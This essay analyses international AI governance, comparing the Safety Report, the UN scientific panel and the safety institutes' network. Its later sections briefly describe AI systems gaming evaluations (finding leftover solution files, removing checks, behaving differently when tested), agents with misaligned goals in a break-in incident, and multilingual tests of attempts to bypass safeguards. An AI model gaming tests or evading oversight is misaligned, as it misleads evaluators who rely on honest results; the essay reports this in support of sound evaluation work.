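Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) asked how the testing bodies could help the others in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, which they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shortly before the Network's founding meeting. They suggested that the Network could offer technical expertise and speed to larger forums, such as the UN's planned scientific panel, and would gain legitimacy from their wider membership in return. Countries with established institutes would be core members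 with votes. Countries newer to the subject could join working groups as associates, and companies could attend some groups as observers. China might join as an associate or take part through individual Chinese research institutions.

Adan and colleagues excluded the question of how much risk from AI is acceptable from the Network's work, because they considered it a "more normative than empirical decision". This is the layered model in its clearest form, but their own paper shows how hard it is to apply, since they also hoped that the Network would build shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds". An institute can measure, for example, that a model completes a simulated cyberattack in three attempts out of ten, but if it sets the safe limit at two out of ten, it is deciding how much risk is acceptable.

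They did not want the Network to test models jointly before release. Companies probably give the British and American governments access because they operate in those countries and feel pressure from those governments. The Network cannot apply similar pressure. Wider sharing could also leak technical details to rivals. National institutes would therefore keep running the tests, and the Network would help them compare methods and some results.

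*Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website that draws on a report by the think tank The Future Society, proposes a similar plan but is more cautious about the UN. It recommends that the Network work with UN bodies selectively, to protect its independence and technical focus. It also recommends that the UN weigh the institutes' advice against that of other countries, so that countries without an institute are still heard. The essay suggests that institutes recognise one another's evaluations, which would save developers from repeating the same test in several countries.

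The Network could work with the OECD to help draft the Safety Report and monitor how companies follow the G7's code of conduct. A testing body that monitors companies in this way is checking compliance with a norm, a task that Ho and colleagues had assigned to the rule-making body.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes a proposal to give the institutes a larger role. They would agree on standard tests and on the level of capability at which a model needs closer scrutiny. Governments could then require developers to notify them when a model passed that level, and could share what they learned with one another. The institutes could also help choose the questions a scientific panel answers, as the UNFCCC does for the IPCC.

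Microsoft wanted common thresholds because governments had already begun to set different ones. At the time, the United States required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU set its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Microsoft expected direct tests of capability to supplement or replace these thresholds.

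The most ambitious of the recent plans would bring testing into a UN negotiation. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that the Global Dialogue produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. The first would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which the UN Panel would develop with national regulators. It would set out shared categories of risk, the thresholds at which developers must disclose information, and a minimum level of transparency. Other annexes would cover matters such as access to computing power and governments' use of AI.

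The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend the first six agreeing on priorities and the outline of the annexes. For the next year they would hold discussions based mainly on the Panel's submissions, including technical briefs on safety thresholds and evaluation protocols. In the last six months they would turn a first draft into a negotiating text and send the result to the General Assembly. Only the Panel would carry out scientific and technical assessment.

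Two parts of this plan fit poorly with the bodies the UN has created. Camelli and de Mooij would have the Dialogue negotiate, although they describe it as a "non-negotiating format". They also expect the Panel to define evaluation protocols, but its mandate is to synthesise existing research. Governments could change both mandates, but they spent almost a year agreeing on the present ones.

In July 2026, Finlay (2026), the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, made a more modest proposal in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She suggested linking the institutes' work with the UN Panel's, so that more of the world has a say in what the institutes measure and how. The Panel would build the evidence, and the Dialogue would use it to guide policymakers. This would require no new treaty or organisation, but someone would still have to decide which test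 results the institutes may share.

### Where do the plans disagree?

| Proposal | Scientific assessment | Do governments approve the science? | Testing | Norms and their force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Intergovernmental commission of experts | Left open; a buffer preferred | Split between a research project and the rule-making body | Standards, possibly with inspections |
| United Nations advisory body | Panel of 30–50 independent experts | No | None; a register of standards for evaluation | Dialogue without binding rules; enforcement left for later |
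| Pouget and colleagues | Broad UN report and a narrow annual one | Yes for the UN report, no for the annual one | Institutes could pass on company data, and their Network might host the annual report | No new rules |
| Morse and colleagues | 15–20 experts with four working groups | Yes, by two-thirds of 40 states | AISI as vice-chair of the risk group | Report goes to the Global Dialogue; no new rules |
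| Adan and colleagues | Other forums, with the Network's help | Not addressed | National institutes; a small secretariat, probably led by the UK and US | Technical consensus only |
| *Safer together* | Other forums, with the Network's help | Not addressed | National institutes; secretariat rotates, stays in one country or sits in the UN or OECD | Help with monitoring the voluntary G7 code |
| Microsoft | Expert panel, with questions partly from the institutes | Not addressed | Network of institutes and partners | National duties to notify, with an agreement to share information |
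| Camelli and de Mooij | UN Panel alone | No | Common framework by the Panel and regulators | Negotiated roadmap with annexes |

The plans differ most over whether governments should approve the science. Supporters of approval believe that governments will ignore a report they had no part in. The IPCC's 1.5 °C report only partly supports this view, because the United States and Saudi Arabia refused to "welcome" it even after governments had approved its summary. The delay caused by approval would also do more harm in AI, where findings go out of date sooner. A vote like the one Morse and colleagues designed would be faster than consensus, but it needs a rule that protects the experts' findings from the majority.

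The dispute over where to host the Network concerns only its secretariat, and the testing laboratories would stay in national hands. *Safer together* compares three options. A secretariat in the UN or OECD would have steadier funding and more credibility with countries that lack an institute, but it might react slowly and find it harder to work with AI companies. A secretariat that rotates among members would share influence more fairly but lose some institutional knowledge at each handover. A single host country would offer continuity, though other members may suspect it of setting the priorities. The Network has since come closest to the last option, with the UK as coordinator. None of these options would let Kenya or Brazil check a British test result independently.

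The proposals also differ on whether anything binding should follow. Ho and colleagues could imagine inspectors, while the UN advisory body put off enforcement. In an annex on information integrity, Camelli and de Mooij write of "enforceable expectations" for online platforms, but adoption by the General Assembly does not by itself make a text binding on states. Microsoft's plan links tests to legal duties most directly, because it would be enforced through national law. It therefore depends on the few countries where the leading developers are based, and one of them could weaken it by repealing a single rule. President Trump, for example, revoked the American reporting requirement in January 2025.

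The eight proposals have much in common, but some of the same people worked on them. Robert Trager of Oxford worked on the 2023 plan, the Carnegie paper and the Oxford design. Guest and Araujo contributed to the Carnegie paper before they wrote about the Network, and Julia Morse wrote a chapter for Microsoft's report. Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 plan, now helps to lead both scientific assessments. This overlap does not make their arguments wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than if eight groups had reached the same view separately.

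### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

Opponents of the idea object to the IPCC itself. James Broughel, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this case soon after the Bletchley summit in a Forbes article, *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. He cited critics who say that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform and that governments can stack the author teams with people who share their ideology. He argued that an AI panel would inherit these faults and might also become a regulator that approves models before they reach the market. He thought the British government had laid a foundation for this at Bletchley, where eight technology companies agreed to let governments oversee tests of their most advanced models before release.

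Jessica Melugin, Broughel's colleague at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, said in *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that global regulation rarely achieves its goals, and gave the IPCC as an example of failure. Melugin also argued that such regulation gives up too much of a technology's benefit because it overstates risk and underestimates human ingenuity. The institute's *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, which Fox News also published, argues that when political representatives help write the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, the science becomes political and extreme scenarios come to dominate what governments read.

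The complaint about political summaries is serious, but the evidence does not show that they lean towards alarm. Pouget and colleagues note that other critics accuse the IPCC of too much optimism, and the Saudi and Chinese objections in the March 2023 approval session would have made the summary less alarming.

An AI panel can work without government approval. Scientists would have run the panel Suleyman proposed, which would have made no policy proposals, and the panel proposed by the UN advisory body would have reached its findings independently. In July 2026, Bengio told reporters that the UN Panel does not recommend policies because doing so would politicise its work, according to IPS News. Melugin's charge that the IPCC failed is misplaced, because the IPCC has never had the power to regulate anyone, and rising emissions are the result of what governments did with its findings.

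Separating the bodies is also the best answer to the fear that a scientific panel will become a regulator, because a group that only reviews research does not test models and cannot withhold licences. Broughel was right to expect governments to take an interest in releases, but the US government did not need a scientific panel to ask OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 preview.

The worry about conformity is harder to dismiss, because a panel under pressure to produce one agreed message could hide disagreement among scientists. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports that Bengio himself has said there is less scientific consensus about AI than about climate. A panel could also be pessimistic by design if its founders told it to study only risks, as the Safety Report's founders did.

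But scientists do not need a consensus before they start. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, another essay on the OECD's site, notes that the IPCC was seven years old when it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It matters more that a panel reports its disagreements. Morse and colleagues proposed that their experts include every credible position. The Safety Report's interim edition printed the Irish dissent about its tone, which is much the same complaint as Broughel's.

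## Do the scientific panels only assess?

On paper, both scientific assessments only assess, and both have a rule against recommending policy. Their publications show whether they follow that rule. Their independence depends on who appoints, pays and assists their authors.

### A British commission with foreign advisers

The UK originally commissioned the Safety Report and asked Bengio to chair it after the Bletchley summit, with advice from a panel of government nominees. The UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists members from 30 countries and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. Its membership list shows that some governments chose officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and others chose academics, such as Brazil's nominee, a professor at the University of São Paulo. Besides advising, the nominees promote the report's findings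 in their own countries.

Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations", and the chair has the final decision. Bengio and the nominees agreed on these rules (UK government, 2025). When ministers announced them, the UK government said that they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. However, no government approves the Safety Report's text, although government approval is the IPCC's best-known practice. A nominee who still disagrees after attempts at consensus can ask for the report to note the dissent, as Ireland's nominee did over the tone of the interim edition.

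Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the role of the governments' nominees as "technical feedback only". Their list of nominating governments includes China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, which took part in the Bletchley summit. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A later draft goes to the nominees and to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the 2026 edition, which assesses the kind of product they sell, though the writers decided which comments to accept.

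Much of the secretariat sits in the UK's safety institute, AISI. The 2026 edition lists 14 secretariat staff, nine from AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The contact address belongs to the British technology ministry, and the Crown owns the copyright. Britain was meant to be a temporary host, but it was still providing the secretariat more than two years after the Bletchley summit.

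This arrangement involves testers in assessing their own field, because the Safety Report considers how far governments can rely on model tests. A secretariat can influence a report without changing its text, for instance by choosing reviewers or setting deadlines. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this. The 2026 edition also found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, a conclusion that a testing institute would not choose to draw attention to.

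### Does the Safety Report give advice?

Over a third of the 2026 edition deals with risk management, including company safety practices, technical safeguards and ways to make society more resilient. The report is most likely to move from assessment into advice here, and IISD, a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, thought that it had. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, the Safety Report recommends "layering multiple approaches" for robust risk management, and highlights practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

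Findings of this kind can be compatible with the rule. A government could accept the IPCC's 2018 figure for the emissions cuts that a 1.5 °C limit requires and still decide that the goal was too expensive. Similarly, a minister can accept that several safeguards work better together than one alone and still require none of them. An assessment becomes prescriptive when it recommends which goal, law or institution governments should choose. By that standard, the Safety Report is mostly not prescriptive.

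A British and an Indian minister wrote forewords to the report's 2026 edition. These are separate from the main text and identified as the ministers' own. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take a particular safety measure if its model reaches a particular level of capability.

The 2026 edition also drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe how AI might develop by 2030. The Safety Report was still reviewing other people's work, so this did not break its rules. But an organisation whose formal job is to set norms had supplied part of the science. This seems harmless for forecasts, and perhaps useful, since the OECD has economists whom the Safety Report lacks.

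### What governments let the UN Panel do

In resolution 79/325, governments in the UN General Assembly limited the UN Panel to synthesising existing research in one non-prescriptive report a year, plus thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. Members may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution contains nothing about testing models or drafting standards.

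The restriction to civilian AI excludes more than weapons from the Panel's work. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interpreted the restriction as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The Panel could still discuss terrorists or criminals who use AI to make a pathogen, and it listed this among the questions scientists understand poorly. But criminals and armies can use the same laboratory technique, so the boundary will be awkward to apply.

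Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may have the same nationality or the same affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so once appointed. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, although it requires donations to the Panel to be public.

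Governments cannot change the text of the Panel's reports, but they kept some power over the Panel as a whole. The Secretary-General proposes the members, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them. The co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The Assembly may also decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue, so a government that dislikes a report can argue for closing the Panel. That decision would be part of the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, which it plans to begin in 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

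### What the drafts show

The final resolution replaced the two bodies in the March 2025 draft with a single 40-member panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended adding two advisory councils, one for civil society and one for industry with seats for large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI. It would also have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

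The resolution created neither council, so companies have no formal advisory role. But it lets company employees join the Panel itself if they disclose their interests, and two from the same company could serve together. Some company employees are therefore authors, whereas the Oxford plan would have kept them further from the main text.

Governments widely agreed that the Panel needed protection from big technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They argued more about protection from governments, which divided developing countries from richer ones. They also wanted to keep UN agencies at a distance, because these compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Governments declined to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat and instead called for support from across the UN system. Because they could not agree on detailed working principles,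 they adopted a vague resolution.

The resolution passed by consensus, but the General Assembly voted on the members, approving the 40 names on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. By contrast, Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* called the appointments a "decisive step" towards basing global debates on independent expertise.

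The United States could not stop the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority. The IPCC works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision for months. Two of the members are American, as IISD notes, but they do not represent their government.

The American objection seems misdirected as a complaint about the Panel's powers, because the Panel cannot govern anything. The objection is stronger when applied to a few passages that the Panel later wrote.

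### How the procedure differs from the IPCC's

In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest and on preparing and approving reports. The intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, works the same way. The UN Panel has no such plenary. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules of procedure and then administer them, with no guidance from the resolution. The same few people may therefore decide what counts as a conflict of interest and whether a colleague has one.

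| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the leaders? | Member governments | The UK government | The Panel's own members |
| Who sets the rules? | Governments in plenary | The chair and the government nominees | The co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who comments on drafts? | Experts and governments, in three rounds | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society | Panel members for the July 2026 report, with wider consultation to follow |
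| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, line by line for the summary | No | No |
| What happens to disagreement? | Governments bargain until they reach consensus | The report can note a dissent | Members agree broadly and need not endorse every point |

The Panel works faster because it doesn't have to consult governments. It first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic UN transcript.

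Parts of the report show signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy instead gives roughly 60% as the share of United States employment in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Only the chapter cites a source. An outside reviewer would probably have caught this, but the Panel's account of its process mentions no outside review and describes the report as a foundation for consulting external experts later.

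Ressa did describe one safeguard. With 40 scientists from different countries, she said, the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation, so the report represents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Agreement among the members is a partial check on the report, as government approval is in the IPCC. It should make exaggeration less likely, but it would not expose a mistake that all 40 share.

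The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could still produce a more careful report. On its *Preliminary Report* web page, which introduces the July document, the Panel promises another annual report for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. In a press release (2026), it calls that report its "first comprehensive report".

### Where the July report goes beyond assessment

At the launch, reporters kept asking the co-chairs for advice. An Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse AI models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. An AFP journalist suggested that decades of describing climate change had not worked, and that the Panel might have to go further. According to the UN transcript, Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts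 the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

The July report keeps less strictly to assessment than its co-chairs do. Its governance section lists venues where governments, developers and scientists already talk to one another, such as the AI summits and the standards bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and concludes that "more sustained processes are needed". It then describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting a continuous dialogue open to every country, alongside the existing venues.

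The same section favours what the Panel calls a "balanced approach", which would combine binding legislation and sectoral regulation with softer measures such as ethics codes, technical standards and voluntary commitments by developers. Many lawyers would agree, but a government that prefers to leave AI to the market, or to regulate it strictly, would not consider this a neutral description.

The Panel cites no research for these passages, although it gives references for every other point in the section. That is a serious weakness in a body whose job is to synthesise research. The Panel's own findings also give it little basis for saying which combination of laws is best. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, reported that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness", and called the evidence on whether they work "thin" in its list of evidence gaps.

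Other parts of the report are firmer. The chapter on human rights and democracy calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required". Ressa told reporters that this was the report's "strongest directional claim". The Panel supports the claim with research on persuasion and on algorithms that promote emotionally charged material, but calling this shift the most urgent is a judgement about priorities. A government that worries more about unemployment could accept all of this research and still consider another change more urgent.

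The Panel also takes a position on children's access to AI. It argues that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health and would not protect adults. That argument is mostly factual, but the Panel adds that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and so recommends a type of law, though not a particular one.

Some passages favour the UN itself. The Panel suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help" with the cost of building AI outside the leading countries. It also explains what makes it unique, and there it "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. The Panel assumes this rather than establishing it, and the United States rejected it in February. American officials could fairly cite these passages as evidence that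 a scientific panel was arguing for its parent organisation.

These passages fill perhaps two pages of a 58-page report, and most of the rest is ordinary assessment. On jobs, for example, the Panel cites American data showing a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It concludes that research cannot yet establish what AI will do to the labour market. On economic growth, it reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output, and explains that they differ mainly in their assumptions.

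The lapses are mostly in the parts on governance and rights, perhaps because scholars in those fields usually write about what ought to happen. The Panel could have avoided most of them with small changes. For instance, it could have reported that existing forums exclude many countries and that a UN platform would include them, without recommending the platform.

### From reviewing research to judging an incident

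The Panel's first thematic brief, in September, raises another question about its mandate because it examined a single event, the Hugging Face break-in. According to the United Nations, the brief relates its findings on the incident to wider research on AI agents whose goals differ from those of their developers. That connection probably brings the brief within the mandate, but explaining one failure is closer to investigating an accident than to reviewing literature.

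The brief is scientifically cautious. It separates what happened in the incident from what might happen with more capable agents, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. It also does not treat uncertainty about that risk as a reason for confidence. The publicity around the brief was less restrained. According to the press release, the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The Panel published an unedited advance version while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly.

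Publishing while governments are gathered makes sense for a body that wants them to read its work. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. If the Panel uses briefs for the most urgent and political subjects, they will attract the most attention despite being its least reviewed work.

### Has the Panel shown that it is independent?

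The July report gives little evidence of the Panel's independence, which it covers in one short paragraph. Members serve as individuals, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. UN regulations on the conduct of experts also apply to them. The list of members gives each person's name and country but not their employer, so a reader cannot tell from it who works for an AI company.

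The press release goes further, describing the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". This is hard to reconcile with the Council on Foreign Relations' count, which found that four members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. A promise not to take instructions does not solve this problem, since employees can know which findings would hurt their company without being told. Disclosure would help outsiders judge, but only if it is public.

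The Panel's connection to the UN raises similar doubts. Governments had not wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, yet that office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates it. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, worked on the July report, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. There is no evidence that any of them wrote the lines in favour of a UN platform, but it is reasonable to suspect that they did, because the report had so much help from UN staff and cites no research for recommending a role for the UN.

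The *FAQ* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The drafting staff answer to the Panel on content, and to their university only on administrative matters. Panel members must also disclose conflicts of interest throughout their terms. These rules are sensible and make crude interference unlikely, but they do not let anyone outside check whether the Panel follows them.

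Funding is a smaller concern. Because the General Assembly told the UN to support the Panel within existing resources, the Panel relies on donations. According to its July report, it "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor. Naming the donors is good practice, and none of the three countries is home to a leading AI developer. The Safety Report depends more on a single government, since Britain commissioned it and provides most of its secretariat.

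The Council on Foreign Relations reasonably suggests that the Panel should be open about how it chooses its procedures, show that it follows them independently, and adopt rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. The Panel had done little of this in public when its preliminary report appeared. It could address most of the criticism before May 2027 by publishing its rules, its members' interests and, as the IPCC does, the comments of outside reviewers. None of these steps would need a General Assembly vote.

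### Two reports with one chair in common

Bengio makes the final decision on the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Ressa. At least three other members of the UN Panel have also worked on the Safety Report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran contributed to the 2025 edition.

The UN's answer to the charge of duplication is not very convincing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls itself the first global scientific body devoted to AI in its FAQ, and contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports". But the Safety Report had by then appeared in an interim version and two full editions, with advisers from about 30 countries. The UN Panel has a stronger claim to represent the world, because the General Assembly appointed its members and its report goes to every government.

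The Safety Report has done more to avoid overlap. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that it would complement the UN Panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The UN Panel writes about most of these, and about subjects that the Safety Report barely covers, such as farming, schools and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. For example, it reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides". Eritrea's health minister needs to know about such errors, but a report about frontier risks would probably leave them out.

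The two reports still overlap on cyberattacks, manipulation, jobs and loss of control. On these subjects the UN Panel often relies on the Safety Report, which it cites at least seven times. Its main message on governance, the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, also comes from the Safety Report. A synthesis should use good earlier ones, and doing so saves work. But a minister who finds the same warning in both reports may mistake it for two independent opinions.

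A shared chair has practical advantages. Bengio can steer the two groups toward different topics and keep their definitions consistent, and governments are less likely to receive contradictory reports to quote against each other. Pouget and colleagues, who wanted two separate assessments, also thought the two might share advisers. They advised publishing on different dates, and the current schedule is roughly in line with that, with the Safety Report coming out in the winter and the UN Panel's report in the summer.

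Shared leadership reduces variety in a field where experts disagree about basic questions. Bengio is a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI and told reporters that he takes part in policy debates outside the Panel. He is entitled to do so, and the 39 other members can overrule him on the Panel. But a government that doubts his judgement has no other international assessment to turn to, because he helps to lead both. And if the Safety Report gets a risk wrong, the UN Panel may well repeat the mistake with the authority of 40 experts from 37 countries.

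## Do the safety institutes only test?

When the Network's ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024, they agreed on a founding mission to work together on research, guidance and inclusion as well as testing. They planned to run joint testing exercises and share some results from their own evaluations. Guidance included shared approaches to interpreting test results, and inclusion meant involving countries in every region. The mission gave the Network no power to approve models or make rules for its members.

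Interpretation is the part of this mission closest to norm-setting, because an institute that calls a result alarming is judging how much risk is acceptable. In a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, the founders also called for assessments to be transparent and reproducible, among other things. The Network's stated job was therefore wider than that of the scientific panels, whose founders told them to avoid recommendations.

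### Three joint tests

The Network ran its first joint test as a pilot before the San Francisco meeting, mainly to learn how to test together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, so none of them needed special access. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented details missing from a text it was given.

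Singapore led a second exercise, timed for the Paris summit of February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automated grader's reliability also varied by language.

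The third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The institutes said they cared more about problems of method than about the models' scores, because the science of testing agents was still young. The American institute had helped lead the pilot, but the published accounts of the second and third exercises do not list it as a participant.

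All three exercises were clearly technical tests, and no government appears to have based a decision about a model on them. They also left sensitive pre-release testing to national institutes, as Adan and colleagues had advised.

Some joint work involves only two of the Network's members. The American and British institutes evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a letter to the US Commerce Department, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted their preliminary finding that the model's guardrails do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber ...". That finding could matter to a government deciding whether its agencies should use the model. The Network's own exercises have so far produced nothing that would inform such a decision.

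### From safety to measurement

The members confirmed the Network's new name and focus in San Diego in December 2025. In the UK government's announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the old name. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", and the government called public trust vital to the adoption of AI.

The change narrowed the Network's work and made it less political in one way, because a group that studies measurement has less reason to discuss how much risk is acceptable. But encouraging people to adopt AI is also a policy aim. Two institutes that run the same test properly should get the same result, whether they hope to prevent harm or promote adoption. Their aims are more likely to affect which tests they run.

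As coordinator, the UK helps shape the work and led the drafting of guidance in 2026, but it has no evident authority over the other members. The Americans claim a large share of the credit. NIST describes its centre as the Network's founder and says the consensus from San Diego "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" (CAISI was the centre's name at the time).

AISI published that consensus in February 2026 as a list of eight points. Evaluators should:

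- decide what they are evaluating for before they start;
- explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the work;
- match the test to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its typical performance;
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that policymakers can understand;
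- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of this, but the five open questions were harder. Institutes have since published papers on three of them. Canada's paper on what to disclose is one. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, such as a customer service tool with its data and software, instead of the model alone. France's institute wrote about what to do when time and money are limited. According to AISI, the French paper advises evaluators to ask first which decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision.

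The two remaining questions were how flexible report templates should be and whether evaluators should use "risk models". A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. It might explain how an AI model that scores well on chemistry questions could help somebody make a weapon. Without such a theory, a government cannot tell what a score means for public safety. But building one requires choosing which harms to worry about, and ten governments understandably found this difficult.

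### What the July guidance covers

The July document, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, often with the help of another language model. It assumes evaluators will use existing tests and does not explain how to build new ones.

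Much of the advice is about capability elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators try different prompts and settings. But if they adjust these on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high, much as a student does better on an exam after practising on the real paper. The guidance therefore suggests dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70–80% for adjusting the method, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result only. These shares are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set of questions could use a smaller share for adjustment.

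The way evaluators combine repeated attempts matters just as much. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts. Its average score is 30%. If evaluators give it five attempts and count any success, they are using a measure called pass@5:

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 ≈ 0.83

If evaluators count the task as solved only when most of the five attempts succeed, the score is about 16%. The same model's scores of 16%, 30% and 83% are all correct, but they come from different measures. A bank worried about hackers should probably use the 83%, because an attacker can try again, while a hospital that wants dependable software should use the 16%. The Network leaves the choice of measure to evaluators, and asks them to pick one that suits their purpose and document it.

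The guidance also warns that models may cheat by searching for answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, or removing a check they would otherwise fail. Evaluators should read the transcripts and cut off internet access where the test does not need it. They should also report when a model mentions that it is being tested, since it may behave differently in real use, although a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

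The document does not cover how to interpret results, although the 2024 mission had named interpretation as a subject for shared guidance. It also excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps a person do something dangerous. It does not cover tests of AI agents either, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

AISI's cyber ranges test agents, and the finding about Kimi K3's guardrails concerned safeguards. The ten members have therefore agreed written methods for a simpler kind of test than the ones that most worry governments. They justify this choice by saying that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. That is sensible, but it leaves a gap on security. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating agents, but the guidance refers readers to other publications for details on how to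 confine an agent during a test. AISI says the members will give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

### Is this science or standard-setting?

The July document is measurement science, in the sense that it sets no pass mark and does not say when a company may release a model. Its authors seem to have left such rules out deliberately. The word "should" appears on almost every page, but it is also common in laboratory manuals.

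The safety institutes' testing methods could become the basis for standards. A formal standard is usually a voluntary text that experts agree on through a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization. It can become binding when a law or a contract refers to it. The IPCC's methods for counting emissions began as technical guidance, and governments later made them compulsory at Katowice. A government could do the same with a method for testing AI.

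A footnote in the guidance defines external validity as whether test results hold under real conditions, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate it, along with internal validity and reproducibility. Companies can sign this code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. An evaluator who follows the Network's advice would therefore be doing some of what a European regulator expects, even though the Network has not required it.

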